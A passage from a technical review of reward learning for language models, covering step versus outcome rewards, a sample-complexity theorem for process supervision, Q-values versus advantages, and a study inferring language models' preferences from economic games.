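| Step rewards from repeated attempts | 30.7% | 25.7% | 36.1% | 36.4% |
| rePIRL | 33.5% | 27.7% | 41.6% | 39.8% |

rePIRL also had higher averages than the other three methods in the comparison. Its lead over RLOO ranges from 1.8 to 4.3 percentage points. About three-quarters of the smaller model's lead in maths comes from one contest with only 30 problems, so that result is weak evidence. The clearest advantage of step rewards appeared when the researchers trained a model only on problems it had failed. Outcome rewards gave it almost nothing to learn from at first, but step rewards improved its accuracy early on and led to a better final result.

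These step rewards come from both demonstrations and the model's own attempts. A checker sorts the attempts during training, and the method treats the correct ones as further expert solutions. Wu and colleagues found that this made training more stable. Their derivation assumes that the result of each token is certain, and they leave agents that act in a wider environment to future work.

### Whether step labels reduce the data needed

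Step labels are expensive, so it is useful to know whether a learner can do as well with outcomes alone. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, with a fixed set of recorded trajectories, outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision. The extra data may grow as a power of the number of steps, but not exponentially.

The method looks for step rewards that add up to each trajectory's recorded total. An error in one step could cancel an error in another, but trajectories that share a state limit how often this can happen. For example, the trajectories might have two possible openings and two possible endings, and all pass through the same halfway point.

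| | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|
| First opening | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Second opening | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The totals show that the second opening is better by 0.1 and the second ending by 0.2. They don't show how to divide the total between opening and ending, but that division doesn't affect any policy's return.

For a new policy, the error in the estimated return is at most a constant times

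H^(3/2) × √(C log(N/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded trajectories, N the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the data covers the new policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some state and how often the recorded policy did so. For the same error and the same C, doubling the number of steps multiplies the data required by eight.

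C compares policies on single steps rather than whole trajectories. Suppose the recorded policy chose at random between two options at each of ten steps, and the new policy always takes the first. If the state is only the step number, the new policy takes each action at most twice as often as the recorded one, so C is 2, even though the new policy follows its full trajectory 1,024 times as often.

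Text loses most of this benefit because each state contains everything written so far. Two different openings never lead to the same state, and by the tenth step C is 1,024 as well. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of DPO. Process supervision has the same coverage problem in text, so step labels still have no exponential advantage under the theorem, but the theorem may not guarantee that either method can learn from a realistic amount of data. The theorem also covers only recorded data, whereas RARO and rePIRL keep generating new attempts.

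Researchers commonly derive step rewards from outcomes by having a model finish a partial solution many times and using the success rate as the reward for the latest step. This rate is a Q-value, and Jia and colleagues prove that adding up Q-values can favour the wrong policy.

Suppose approach A leads to a partly correct answer worth 0.6. Approach B leads to a full answer worth 1, but the model usually gets the second step wrong, so B's first step has a Q-value of 0.1. The Q-values sum to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for B, so a learner that maximises this sum picks A.

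Advantages avoid the problem. If the model starts with either approach half the time, the value at the start is 0.35. The advantages are then 0.25 and 0 for A, and −0.25 and 0.9 for B, so B's total is correctly higher, by 0.4. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy, even a poor one, lead to the same optimal policy as the original reward.

### What the learned rewards represent

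The rewards learned from expert reasoning measure how closely a solution resembles good solutions. That is enough to improve answers, but it doesn't show what people value. For example, an expert who correctly works out 15% of 80 reveals almost nothing about why anyone wanted the answer. In the MMLU-Pro and rePIRL experiments, language models wrote the demonstrations, so any preferences in them may not be a person's.

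The tests also measure performance instead of the accuracy of the reward. Abbeel and Ng made the same distinction about their driving algorithm, which could match a driver's performance without recovering the driver's reward. Fanconi and colleagues found training runs in which the learned reward rose but the share of correct answers didn't.

Poetry is the most subjective of these tasks, but RARO's reward for it depends on whether a critic picks the model's poem over the expert's, and the critic could rely on any feature that distinguishes the two. No one asked the poets what they valued, and Cai and colleagues list a more interpretable reward as future work. A person's choices reveal more about their values when their aims conflict, as when a doctor has to choose between a complete explanation and one the patient can follow.

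### Inferring the preferences of language models

Language models can also be the demonstrators. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games in which money for themselves, money for a partner, equality and the environment could conflict. Players contributed to a public good in one game, contributed to avoid a shared loss in another, and drew on a common resource in the third. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and the partner followed a rule disclosed to the model.

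The researchers assumed that a player values an outcome at

θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θₙE

where X is the player's money, Y the partner's money and E the effect on the environment. The weights θₘ, θₑ and θₙ represent concern for money, equality and the environment, and θₐ is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner.

They estimated these weights together with five parameters that describe how the player chooses. Two concern planning, namely a discount factor and the probability of considering only the current round. The other three are a tendency to repeat the previous action, a rate of completely random choices, and β.

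An observer who wrongly assumes that a player considers only the current round could mistake planning for generosity. Suppose each token that a player contributes returns 0.6 to both players, and the partner copies the player's last contribution. A player who contributes one more token loses 0.4 now and gains 0.6 next round. A selfish player who plans ahead gains 0.2 overall, and so contributes. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same player expects to lose 0.1 and doesn't contribute. A player who considers only the current round but cares equally about both players values the contribution at 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1, and so also contributes.

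Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 tests of preferences, such as dividing money between themselves and another person. Ten were established, and the researchers designed the other five. Without instructions about what to value, all three models appeared to value their own money and the other person's about equally in these tests. In the games, their concern for the partner was close to zero, and they also gave the environment less weight.

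This difference remained in the last round of each game, when there was nothing left to plan for. Short-sighted planning therefore can't explain it.

In another experiment, the researchers used 24 written personas to tell the models what to value. The inferred weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the separate tests. But the same instruction could produce different weights in different games. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the shared-loss game, 0.88 in the public-goods game and 0.42 in the common-resource game. The researchers suggest that the games may differ in how well they separate one motive from another.

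The full model generally predicted choices in new scenarios better than simpler models did. Keeping the instructed preferences and fitting only the five behavioural terms made predictions worse, as did fitting the preferences while assuming perfect planning and almost no noise.

These comparisons don't show that the planning terms improved prediction. The version with perfect planning also removed the softmax noise, repetition and random choices, any of which could account for the difference. None of the four main benchmarks tests the planning terms directly. A direct test would keep the other three terms and the fitted preferences, set the discount factor to 1 and the probability of one-round planning to 0, and compare predictions.

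A model fitted to one game also predicted choices in another, usually at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the instructed preferences. But the researchers transferred the preferences and behavioural terms together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. They acknowledge that estimating both together doesn't uniquely separate what a language model prefers from how it makes decisions.
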